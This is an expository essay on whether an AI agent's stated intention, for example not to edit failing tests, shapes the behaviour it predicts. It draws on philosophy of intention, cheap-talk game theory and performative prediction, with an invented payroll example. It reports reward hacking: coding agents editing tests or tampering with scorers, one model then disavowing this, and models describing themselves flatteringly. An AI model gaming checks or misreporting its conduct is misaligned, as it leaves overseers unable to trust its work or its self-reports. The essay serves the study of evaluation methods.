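# How a stated intention in context changes the AI behavior it predicts

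## What happens when a model is asked what it will do

A language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do coding agents, which can also open and change files and run programs. Developers and safety testers often ask such a system what it would do in some situation, and it usually gives a sensible answer. That answer stays in the text the model reads when the situation comes up, so the prediction becomes one of the inputs to the behavior it predicts. The prediction may therefore be self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true at least partly because the model made it.

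### What a model reads when it acts

A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes this as a cycle. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, which gives every possible next token a score. A rule then picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats.

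Each output depends on two things, the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while people use the model. Anthropic's tutorial *parametric memory and context* traces a model's built-in factual knowledge to them. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the results those tools return, and the model's own earlier replies. With the larger Claude models, the context can run to a million tokens, so an answer from the start of a long job may still be there near the end.

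A session is one continuous exchange with a shared context. OpenAI's *conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the software around the model has to send the earlier messages and replies along with the new one, or fetch them from a saved conversation. A separate session uses the same weights but starts without the earlier text, so the model has no record of what it said before.

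A memory tool can carry a model's earlier answer into a new conversation. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* describes one, a directory of files outside the context that the model can write to in one conversation and read in another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context, then loads instruction files that people wrote and notes that the agent saved. An earlier answer reaches a new session only if a person or the agent has copied it into such a file, and the model then reads it like any other text. Anthropic warns users that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings. Blocking an action regardless of what the model decides requires a separate control.

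An answer can also be lost from the context before a session ends. When a conversation nears the context limit, the service can replace its earlier parts with a summary, which may omit one sentence about what the agent intends to do.

A model can say it has made a decision without having stored one. Shkolnikov shows this with a simple game. A user tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the experimenter removes all randomness up to that last question and allows it in the final reply. Every run is then identical until the reveal, yet different runs can produce different numbers, so no run can have held a number of its own beforehand.

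Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. As long as two or more words fit everything the host has revealed, the correct reply to some guess depends on which word is the secret one. A model that works only from the visible conversation gives each possible reply with the same probability whichever word is secret, so it cannot be reliably right in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues tested giving the model a private notebook to update and reread at every turn, and with it the model could keep to one word.

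Written reasoning could serve as such a notebook. Many models write out intermediate steps before they reply, but the chat services that Baldelli and colleagues examined discarded those steps after each turn. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context for its recent Opus and Sonnet models but removes it for older ones and for its Haiku models. A tester who wants to know what was in a model's context when it acted also has to check whether its earlier reasoning was kept.

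A model still has settled tendencies, which are stored in its weights and present in every session. But apart from any reasoning the service keeps, it has nowhere private to store a decision it made earlier in the conversation. If the model states the decision, that statement stays in the conversation and is part of the model's input at every later step.

### A coding agent and some failing tests

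Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, before it starts work on a payroll program, whether it would edit failing tests to make them pass. The tests are short pieces of code that check whether the program computes what it should. The agent answers, "I will not edit the tests." Later in the same session, several tests fail and the agent's repairs do not help. Nothing prevents it from editing the test files so that every test passes, though the payroll would still be wrong.

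The agent's answer is a self-prediction, meaning a model's statement of what it will or would do in a described situation. Because the agent phrased its answer as a decision, the answer is also a stated intention. "I would probably leave the tests alone" would be a self-prediction but not a stated intention.

Agents sometimes get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built programming tasks in which an agent can edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into its program, and they saw two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, cheat outright. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the code that scored it and disavowed such methods when asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine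 Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes a case closer to the payroll agent. It gave models coding tasks with one test that contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when asked, but it cheated on most of the tasks. The asking and testing took place in separate conversations, so the result leaves open what GPT-5.6 would have done if its own refusal had been in the context.

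### Four explanations for a match

Suppose the payroll agent leaves the tests alone, as it said it would. Four explanations fit this result, and only some of them give the tester any reason to trust the agent's next answer. The most natural explanation is that the agent knew what it would do.

The model's statement and its later behavior may match because a standing tendency of the model produces both. Training that taught the model to respect tests would lead it to answer "I will not" and also to leave the files as they are. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this common-cause coupling. Testers hope for this explanation because the tendency is in the weights, so it persists in sessions where nobody asks the model anything. It does not require the model to examine itself, since training could have instilled both the words and the conduct.

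A model's answer about what it will do may also influence what it does. The statement effect is the change in behavior caused by which answer is in the context. If a coding agent has said "I will not edit the tests," editing them would fit poorly with the earlier text. The agent may also treat its answer as information, for instance about what the developer expects, so some consistency with it is reasonable. A consistency bias is a pull toward the earlier answer that is stronger than the answer deserves as evidence. The same pull could do harm, since an agent that answered "I might, if nothing else works" could become more likely to edit the tests because it said so. Because a model's own answer also reflects its tendencies, experimenters sometimes use a planted statement, which is an answer they write themselves and insert as if the model had given it.

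A model's statement does not necessarily pull its later behavior toward it. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a questionnaire about patience and found that a sentence about pressure shifted the answers much further when the calm answers were already in the same conversation. The later answers moved away from the earlier ones. The comparison does not show whether the earlier answers or the follow-up form of the request caused this, but the result is a reason not to assume that models simply repeat themselves.

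Asking a model what it will do can change its behavior, whatever it answers. This change is the question effect. A developer who asks an agent about edited tests shows it that somebody cares about them and may be checking, which could make the agent more careful. The question could also suggest an option the agent would not otherwise have considered. METR suspected something similar when o3 cheated far more often on tasks that showed it the whole scoring function, since seeing the function may have primed the model to consider bypassing it. Kocielnik and colleagues report a version of the question effect in which models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, though nobody had told them to. Their term, within-session context priming, covers any match between what a model says and what it later does that depends on the earlier exchange still being in the context, so it includes both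 the question effect and the statement effect. The two are worth separating for the payroll agent because it could give different answers to the same question.

The remaining possibility is that the prediction matches a common behavior by chance. If the agent hardly ever edits tests, "I will not" comes true nearly every time, even if the agent has no information about itself and merely repeats what assistants usually say. The baseline is the unasked rate, which is how often the model does the act without being asked to predict it. This rate appears to be very low for some current models and tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight coding models on twenty tasks, found recent Claude models largely free of reward hacking. A promise of good conduct from one of them is therefore likely to come true on those tasks, however the model arrived at it.

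In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behavior and compared the predictions with the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general". The general answers predicted the models' behavior at least as well. A model can evidently get a good deal right about itself from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Researchers still disagree about whether models also draw on some other knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments in which models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. Some researchers attribute this advantage to privileged access to the model's own workings, while others point out that a model is more similar to itself than any other model is, which could explain the advantage without such access.

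The four explanations can all be true at once. An agent that already leaves tests alone nearly always may become a little more careful when asked what it will do, and more careful still once its own refusal is in context. The transcript looks the same whichever of these contributed most to its behavior.

### Why testers ask, and how the answer can mislead them

Asking a model what it will do takes much less work than building the situation and watching what happens. Blandfort and Pawar point out that tests of behavior cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use. Long tasks with tools and several parties take a lot of work to build and are hard to measure faithfully. Testers cannot responsibly stage some situations, such as giving an agent real access to a hospital's records during a real emergency. A model may also recognize that a situation is staged. METR presented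 one task to o3 as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, but conceded that the model could probably see through the setting and might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Asking avoids the need to build a realistic test, provided the tester can rely on the answer.

To find out whether she can, she compares answers with behavior in cases where she can observe both. It is convenient to do this in one session, where she asks the agent, notes its answer, and then runs the task. Suppose she does this many times with the payroll agent, and each time it answers "I will not" and leaves the tests alone. She concludes that the agent does not edit tests and that its statements about what it will do are reliable.

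Customers then open new sessions with the agent, point it at their code and ask for a repair. Nobody mentions editing tests, so the context contains neither the question nor the refusal. If that exchange was what kept the agent from editing tests, it now edits them as often as it does when nobody has asked, a rate she never measured. Kocielnik and colleagues regard separate sessions as the realistic test because, in practice, a model's statements about itself and its later behavior rarely share a context. They advise testers who want to predict behavior in use to collect the two separately.

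Her conclusion about the agent's word is the more dangerous of the two, because she will rely on it where she cannot check it. She asks about the hospital, the agent says it would not touch the records, and she believes it because of the payroll sessions. Errors in such answers are unlikely to cancel out. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to describe themselves flatteringly, attributing less harmful behavior to themselves than to AI agents in general. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which covers a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that what the Anthropic model did on its task was often inconsistent with what it said under separate questioning.

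A shared session can also mislead in the opposite direction. If an agent answers "possibly" when asked whether it would edit the tests, and then edits them because that answer is in its context, the tester may reject a model that would have served customers well.

A developer might also want a stated intention to influence behavior. If stating a refusal makes an agent behave better, he could start every session by asking the agent what it will do. Asking and testing in the same session would then be the right check, because it reproduces what customers will get. But this would test the refusal as a safeguard, so a good result would show that the agent behaves well with the refusal in its context, but not whether it can predict its own behavior.

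## Prediction, intention and promise

When a coding agent writes "I will not edit the tests", it could be making a forecast, expressing an intention or making a promise. A forecast, or prediction in the narrow sense, should rest on evidence and is mistaken if the agent edits the tests after all. An intention settles for the agent what it will do. A promise gives the developer a right to hold the agent to it. A tester who only checks whether the agent did what it said will score all three the same. The differences show when the agent edits the tests anyway, or when something changes between the statement and the act.

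### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) used the word "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as what she called estimates of the future. In her view, an expression of intention differs from an estimate in the kind of justification the speaker would give for it. Suppose the developer asks the agent why it will not edit the tests. If the agent answers, "Because I have left them alone on every project so far", it gives evidence that it will not edit them. If it answers, "Because the payroll would still be wrong", it gives a reason for leaving them alone, and so has expressed an intention. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* points out that this contrast depends on the idea of a reason for acting, which Anscombe takes up only later in the book.

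Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose rye bread is on both lists but the basket holds a white loaf. The detective corrects his record by crossing out "rye". Changing the shopper's list would not help him, because he bought the wrong bread and has to go back for the right one. The detective's list is meant to match what is in the basket, whereas the shopper is meant to fill the basket to match his list. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, gives the modern name for this difference, "direction of fit".

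Anscombe described the shopper's mistake as one of performance, not judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds her qualification that the mistake must not come from a false belief about the means or about what is possible. If the bakery had no rye bread, the shopper misjudged what he could buy. Similarly, an agent that says it will not edit tests may fail in two ways. If it changes a file without recognizing it as a test, it has misjudged the file, but if it knowingly edits a test, it has failed to do what it said. A tester who marks the statement only as "false" in both cases does not record which kind of failure occurred.

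### How an intention leads to the act

Anscombe's example shows what counts as fulfilling an intention, but not how an intention leads a person to act. In 1989, the American philosopher David Velleman proposed that an intention is a belief that brings about its own truth. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people have a general desire to know what they are doing. A woman who expects to walk home would be wrong about herself if she went anywhere else, so this desire gives her an additional motive to walk home. Her expectation therefore helps to make itself true. Velleman counts it as an intention because she also wants it to come true and understands that it has this effect.

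Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, objected that this mechanism would work on too many beliefs, which he called the problem of promiscuity. If people tend to do what they expect themselves to do, the tendency should apply to unwelcome expectations as well. Someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word would have a motive to do so, even though neither belief is an intention.

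The British philosopher Paul Grice had earlier raised a different worry, about evidence. If deciding to do something means coming to believe that one will do it, then people form such beliefs without adequate prior evidence, which he called "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman replied that a person may form the belief if she knows it will be true once she holds it. His critics answered that this would also allow a man with no evidence that he can leap a chasm to believe that he can, if he knows that the belief will enable him to do it.

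Bratman's account starts from planning. An intention controls conduct, people reason from it to the steps it requires, and they tend to keep it without reconsidering. This helps when there is no time to think, or when something such as temptation distorts thinking. It also lets a person carry out long projects and lets others coordinate with her, since both depend on her usually doing what she decided earlier. Will Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, applies this account to the design of AI systems. He describes an intention as storing the result of deliberation and making the person more likely to stick to it. An intention also shapes her other plans. For example, somebody who has decided to walk to the bakery will buy only what she can carry home.

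Bratman's critics pose a dilemma. Suppose a man has foolishly decided to drive home through a storm when he has better reason to stay where he is. If his decision gives him a further reason to drive, a bad decision could justify itself, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If it gives him no further reason, a habit of sticking to plans may serve him well over a lifetime but still lead him tonight to do what he has better reason not to do. The encyclopedia's term for this second result is "rational irrationality". Bratman rejected bootstrapping and at first accepted a softened version of the second result. Later he argued that keeping one's plans coherent is part of governing oneself, and so has value apart from its results. Philosophers still dispute how far this answers the objection.

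The dilemma bears on what counts as a consistency bias in a model. A model would show this bias if it kept to its stated intention after learning something that clearly called for a different action. Keeping to the intention under mild pressure alone does not show bias, because on Bratman's account an intention is useful because it persists to some degree.

### What a promise adds

A person can drop an intention on her own authority, but not a promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), wrote that a promise gives the person who receives it "a temporary authority" over the promiser's will in that one matter. If Laura promises Sam a lift home, Sam may require her to drive him or let her off. David Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to know what the other person will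 do.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon derives the obligation from expectations instead. Roughly, if Laura deliberately leads Sam to expect the lift, knowing that he wants to be assured of it, and both understand this, she must drive him unless he consents to her not doing so or she has some special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a promise invites the other person to rely on the act, that is, to plan around it as well as expect it.

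These theories disagree most clearly about promises that nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that no one expects him to keep the next one. Most people would say that he still has to keep it, which is hard to explain if the obligation comes from the expectation. Sam's authority over Laura, by contrast, does not obviously depend on his believing her.

A tester can use these distinctions without deciding whether a program can owe anything. If an agent says "I will not edit the tests" and a developer therefore skips reviewing the test files, he has relied on the agent. If he later says "You need not keep to that," he has released the agent from its statement. The tester can vary both the reliance and the release and watch what the agent does.

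### Announcements that cost nothing

Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use the term "cheap talk" for statements that do not bind the speaker as a promise does. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The speaker loses nothing by making the statement, remains free to act differently, and cannot prove that it is true.

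Cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no reward or penalty in themselves, can still be informative if the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that has to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, without knowing her ability. If Sally prefers whichever job suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so her claim tells the company nothing.

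Even in the friendlier case, the theory allows an outcome in which the company ignores whatever Sally says. She then has no reason to say anything meaningful, which justifies ignoring her. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines this as a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's message does not depend on what she knows and the listener's response does not depend on the message. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd as a description of people who share a language, since people normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

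The payroll agent's answer is cheap talk in this sense, because the agent loses nothing by writing it and can still edit the tests later. But Sobel's definition of a cheap-talk game also requires that the players' preferences do not depend directly on the messages. A model's words stay in its context, so they may affect its choice even if no listener responds to them. The standard theory leaves out this possibility.

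### A miscount, a dessert and a rival

Suppose the agent has to count the failures in a long log and first says, "I will probably miscount." This statement is about the agent's own future conduct, but like the detective's record, it is supposed to match what happens. The agent would normally support it with evidence, such as earlier miscounts. If the agent then counts correctly, it has not failed to carry out an intention or broken a promise. The case also shows why the promiscuity objection matters, because a speaker with a general drive to confirm her own expectations would have a motive to miscount.

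The same words can express a forecast or an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that an intention is a belief reached by practical reasoning, and they discuss Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who says this because she has not studied is making a forecast. If she says it because she has decided that failing would get her out of a course her parents chose, she is expressing an intention. On their view, she believes the same thing in both cases but reaches that belief differently.

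Someone who resolves to resist a temptation can intend one thing and predict another. Bridewell gives the example of a dieter who tells himself, "When I order dinner at the restaurant, I will skip dessert." If he has made this resolution ten times and broken it nine, the evidence suggests that he will order dessert, yet he can sincerely intend not to. Anscombe considered cases in which "I am not going to" expresses an intention while "I am going to" expresses a belief, and the dieter could say both without confusion. In a milder example from the encyclopedia's entry on intention, a man intends to mail his bills on the way to work but knows that he is forgetful and does not believe he will.

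Cases like these count against the view that intending an act always involves believing that one will do it. Defenders of the view reply that the forgetful man intends only to try, or that deciding makes him more confident, even if he remains unsure. The dieter's resolution also serves the purpose Bratman assigns to intentions, since he made it before dinner to keep himself from reconsidering when the menu arrives. It would be odd to call it a promise, because only he could hold himself to it and he could release himself at any moment, though some philosophers defend promises to oneself.

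An announcement to a rival works differently. Farrell's main example is firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and he notes that the analysis also covers the choice of a technical standard. Suppose two firms each have their own standard. If both use the same one, its owner earns 3 and the other firm earns 1. If they use different standards, both earn 0. If the firms don't talk and both follow the same strategy, each keeps its own standard with probability 3/4, because keeping and switching then earn a firm the same on average (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). They end up on a common standard with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5%.

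Now suppose each firm first announces, at the same moment, either "We will keep ours" or "We will switch". If exactly one says it will keep its standard, both act on the announcements. Otherwise they ignore them and choose as before, which is worth 0.75 to each. In equilibrium each firm announces "We will keep ours" nine times out of ten, because at that rate either announcement is worth 0.975 to the firm making it. The firms now reach a common standard about 49% of the time. Talking helps, but each firm's wish to get its own way removes most of the benefit. Farrell shows that cheap talk brings partial coordination in games like this, and that even a small conflict of interest prevents full coordination.

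The firm has a motive to say "We will keep ours" whether or not it has decided anything, even though the sentence looks like a stated intention. Anscombe distinguished two ways in which such a sentence can be false: the speaker may be lying, or may fail to carry out the intention. If the firm bluffs and then happens to keep its standard, it has lied even though it did what it said. It hasn't made a promise either, because Scanlon's account requires that the listener want the assurance, and the rival would be glad to see the firm switch.

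### Signs in a model's behavior

Asking a model why it will leave the tests alone does not show which kind of statement it has made, because it can give evidence or reasons for acting equally fluently. Bridewell warns against concluding that a system has a mental state because it reproduces one feature of that state. He suggests listing what the state does in people and testing for each function separately. A tester can apply this by checking whether a statement in the context works like a forecast, an intention or a promise, without deciding whether anything in the model resembles the human state.

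One way to distinguish a prediction, an intention and a promise is to change the agent's reasons after it has said "I will not edit the tests". Suppose the repairs become harder and a deadline approaches. If the statement works only as a prediction, the agent should edit the tests as often as it does under the same pressure without the statement. If it works like an intention, the agent should edit them less often. Now suppose the agent learns that the tax rate has changed and a test still uses the old one. Correcting that test is now part of doing the job properly, so if the statement works like an intention, the agent should reconsider and correct it. An agent that still refuses shows a consistency bias. If the statement works like a promise, the agent should ask the developer to release it from the promise before editing the file.

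A tester can also compare a promise with an intention by having the developer tell the agent that it need not keep its word. This ends a promise, but an intention can survive, because the payroll would still be wrong if the agent edited the tests. An obedient agent may edit the tests more freely after any such permission, so the tester also has to give the permission in sessions where the agent never said anything about the tests.

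The tester can also attribute the same sentence to someone else, since an intention or a promise commits only the speaker. If "I will not edit the tests" has its effect only when the context presents it as the agent's own reply, the agent is treating its own words differently from those of others. If the effect is just as large when the words come from a different agent on an earlier project, the agent is probably using the sentence as information about what developers want or how agents usually behave. A smaller effect would be harder to interpret, because an agent could reasonably take its own record as better evidence about its present task than another agent's record.

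A forecast of error can help separate prediction from intention, because nobody would normally intend to miscount. The tester can plant "I will probably miscount" in some sessions and "I will probably count correctly" in others. If the agent miscounts more often after the first sentence, it is moving toward whatever its context predicts it will do, whether or not it wants to. Bratman thought it absurd for a theory of human intention to imply such a tendency, but it would not be surprising in a program that continues text.

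The remaining test is to vary whether anyone relies on the statement. In one version the developer answers, "Good, I will tell the client that the tests are unchanged." In the other, the agent's reply goes into a log that nobody opens. A forecast or an intention should work equally well in both. An agent that keeps to its words only in the first version is responding to the developer's reliance, as it would with a promise on Thomson's account. But it might only want to avoid misleading the client, so the tester also needs sessions in which the developer tells the client the same thing without having heard from the agent. The result is less informative if the agent keeps to its words when nobody relies on them, because it could be treating them as an intention or as the kind of promise that holds even when nobody believes it. Only its response to being released can then help to distinguish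 the two.

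## Why a match does not show that the prediction was accurate

Whether "I will not edit the tests" is a forecast, an intention or a promise, it comes true if the agent then leaves the tests alone. A tester would like to conclude that the agent predicted its own behavior accurately, but the match alone does not support that conclusion:

1. The tester compares the agent's statement with what the agent does while that statement is in its context.
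2. She wants to know what the agent does when nobody has asked, because customers will use it that way.
3. The question and the answer can each change what the agent does.
4. If the answer pulls the act toward itself, the two will often match even when the answer carries no information about what the agent does unasked.
5. She should therefore expect frequent matches both from an agent that knows its unasked behavior and from one that does not, and the matches alone cannot tell her which she has.

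Steps 3 and 4 are claims about models, and experiments can show that they are false for a particular model. If an agent's answers don't influence its later behavior, a match is good evidence that its prediction was accurate. The argument also leaves open whether the agent has accurate self-knowledge. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in their single-session test cannot distinguish a real disposition from the influence of the context.

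The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start (quoted in Today in Science History). Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this mistake in the definition, so a process counts only if at least some of the people in it think the belief merely reflected the facts.

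Biggs separates the two cases by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. If he would have done equally well under a teacher who thought him mediocre, the belief reflected his ability. If he would have done badly, the belief helped to produce the result. The same test for the payroll agent asks what it would have done with the opposite answer in its context, or with no answer.

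### Four versions of one act

Some notation makes this question precise. Let S be the agent's statement, either "will" or "will not". Let A(s) be what the agent does with statement s in its context, counted as 1 if it edits the tests and 0 if it does not. Then A(will) and A(will not) are its acts after each answer. A(blank) is its act when the tester has asked the question but removed the answer, and A(none) is its act when nobody ever asked. Writing E for the average over many runs, E[A(none)] is the unasked rate, and the two effects are:

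- statement effect = E[A(will)] − E[A(will not)]
- question effect = E[A(blank)] − E[A(none)]

A positive statement effect means that giving an answer makes the agent more likely to act in line with it. A negative effect makes this less likely, and Merton called the social version a "suicidal prophecy". With a negative effect, a well-informed agent would look worse at predicting its own behavior in a shared session than it is.

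Agreement within a session is how often the stated intention, S, matches A(S), what the agent does after stating it. Accuracy about unasked behavior is how often S matches A(none), what the agent does when it isn't asked. In any one run the tester has either asked or not asked, so she has to compare groups of runs to measure both. Unlike someone studying teachers and pupils, she can restart the same agent on the same job as often as she likes.

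### An invented payroll test

The numbers in this example are invented. When nobody asks, the payroll agent edits the tests in 40% of runs. In another 100 runs, the tester first asks the agent whether it will edit them. In 95 runs it answers "I will not", but it edits them anyway in 9 of those. In the other 5 it answers "I will", and it edits them in 4 of those. Its answer matches what it does in 86 + 4 = 90 runs, so the agent appears to predict itself with 90% accuracy.

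She now compares the same answers with separate runs in which nobody asked for a prediction. The 95% of answers that say "will not" are right 60% of the time, and the 5% that say "will" are right 40% of the time, so overall agreement is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59%. Always answering "will not" would have been right 60% of the time.

This calculation treats all runs as alike. If they covered 100 different projects, the agent might say "will" only about projects where it would edit the tests unasked, and she would have to pair the runs by project to see this. Even then, its accuracy could be at most 65%, well below 90%. If it edits the tests on 40 projects but says "will" about only 5, it can be right about at most those 5 and the 60 where it doesn't edit them.

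To find out where the other matches come from, she changes what is in the context:

| What the context contains | Runs in which the agent edits the tests |
|---|---|
| No question | 40% |
| The question, with the answer removed | 30% |
| The question and a planted "I will not" | 12% |
| The question and a planted "I will" | 70% |

The question effect is 30 − 40 = −10 points, so the agent is somewhat more careful once somebody has asked. The statement effect is 70 − 12 = 58 points. The agent answers "will not" 95% of the time, so it should edit the tests in 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 70, or about 15%, of the sessions where it gives its own answer. The tester saw 13%. The question accounts for 10 points of the expected drop from 40% to 15%, and the answers account for the other 15.

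Suppose the tester replaces the agent's answer with a coin toss before each run, planting "I will" for heads and "I will not" for tails. These answers contain no information about the agent, yet they match its behavior in 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 88 = 79% of runs. When compared with runs in which the agent was not asked for a prediction, they are right half the time, as expected by chance. Planting "I will not" every time gives 88% agreement, almost as high as the figure that impressed the tester.

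When the agent gave its own answer, it made the edit in 4 of the 5 runs where it said "I will" and in 9 of the other 95, a difference of about 71 percentage points, compared with 58 when the answer was planted. The wider gap could mean that the answer and the edit have a common cause, such as an especially tempting project, but the evidence is weak because one edit more or less among the five "I will" runs would change the gap by 20 points.

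### When the agent gives a percentage

The tester might ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Let b(p) be the rate at which the agent edits the tests after stating probability p, and suppose that b(p) = 0.12 + 0.58p. The rate is then 12% after "no chance" and 70% after "certain", consistent with the planted answers.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they say. Suppose the agent edits the tests in 40% of runs when it isn't asked for a prediction, and it correctly states 40% when asked. It then edits the tests in 0.12 + 0.58 × 0.40, or about 35%, of runs, and the tester marks it down for overestimating. To be calibrated, it has to state a probability p that satisfies p = 0.12 + 0.58p, so p = 0.12 / 0.42, or about 29%. An agent that states 29% passes the test perfectly but underestimates the rate customers will see by 11 points.

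A value that comes true when stated, so that b(p) = p, is a fixed point. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of "performative" forecasts, which influence what they forecast. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges him more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely. The paper calls a predictive model stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. Repeated retraining leads to such a model if the penalty for errors is mathematically well behaved and small changes in the model do not change the data too much.

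Retraining can make an agent's self-knowledge worse, as it does for the payroll agent. Each month the developer corrects the agent's stated probability to the rate he last observed in shared sessions. The stated probability falls from 40% to 35%, 32% and 31%, then settles at 29%. Each correction moves the agent's answer further from the unasked rate, though the developer believes he is teaching the agent about itself. The move to 29% is still a success by the standard in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey that describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves induce.

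Fixed points are also easy to find. If b(p) has no jumps, it must equal p somewhere, because b(0) is at least 0 and b(1) is at most 1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the use of this idea in economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can defeat them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated forecasts nevertheless exist. Perdomo adds that a forecaster who can choose at random among several forecasting rules can find them efficiently by publishing forecasts and watching the outcomes, even if people's reactions jump. The forecaster does not need to know how people react, or what would have happened without a published forecast.

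In the extreme case b(p) = p, the agent edits the tests at exactly the rate it states, whether that is 0%, 40% or 90%. The developer learns what to expect in this session, but nothing about the agent that was settled before it answered. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stability in such self-fulfilling settings as "a vacuous guarantee of performance". Perdomo proves that forecasts can be calibrated in a very demanding sense and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and this agent is an example. If it states 50% every time, it edits the tests in half of its runs, and the forecast does not help anyone tell which half. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have been right in every run.

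Between these extremes, influence can make some forecasts come true and others fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right if published, so calibration gives the newspaper no reason to choose 10%, the forecast depositors would prefer.

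### What a score rewards

Developers may want to reward an agent for good self-predictions, so it matters which answers earn the reward. Forecasters use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting what she believes. The quadratic rule, for example, penalizes the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee that honest reporting has the best expected score assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

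Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where a different forecast earns a better expected score. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

The payroll agent shows why. After it states p, its expected quadratic penalty is

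(p − b(p))² + b(p)(1 − b(p)).

The first term measures how far the stated probability is from the rate that follows it. The second measures how unpredictable the act is, and the agent can reduce it by acting closer to never or always. If the agent states 40%, the rate at which it edits the tests when it isn't asked for a prediction, its average penalty is 0.230. The penalty is 0.204 for the calibrated answer of 29%, and 0.120 for an answer of 0%, which is the lowest available. An agent trained on this score would learn to say that there is no chance of an edit, and would then edit the tests in 12% of runs. Its answer would be 12 percentage points too low for those runs and 40 points too low for runs in which it isn't asked.

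The problem remains under the logarithmic scoring rule, which developers also use to train language models to predict text. The agent then scores best by stating about 6%, after which it edits in about 16% of runs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, a rule can be chosen to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to calibration as one likes. But any such rule has to penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which they consider impractical. No rule can do this with three or more outcomes, and the payroll agent has three once the tester distinguishes editing a test from deleting it. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed from it averaged 0.10.

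The paper also describes training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, as the developer did with his monthly corrections. These methods lead to fixed points and give the agent no reason to prefer one over another. For the payroll agent, the result is still 29%. That figure accurately describes what happens after the agent speaks, but it does not reflect the 40%.

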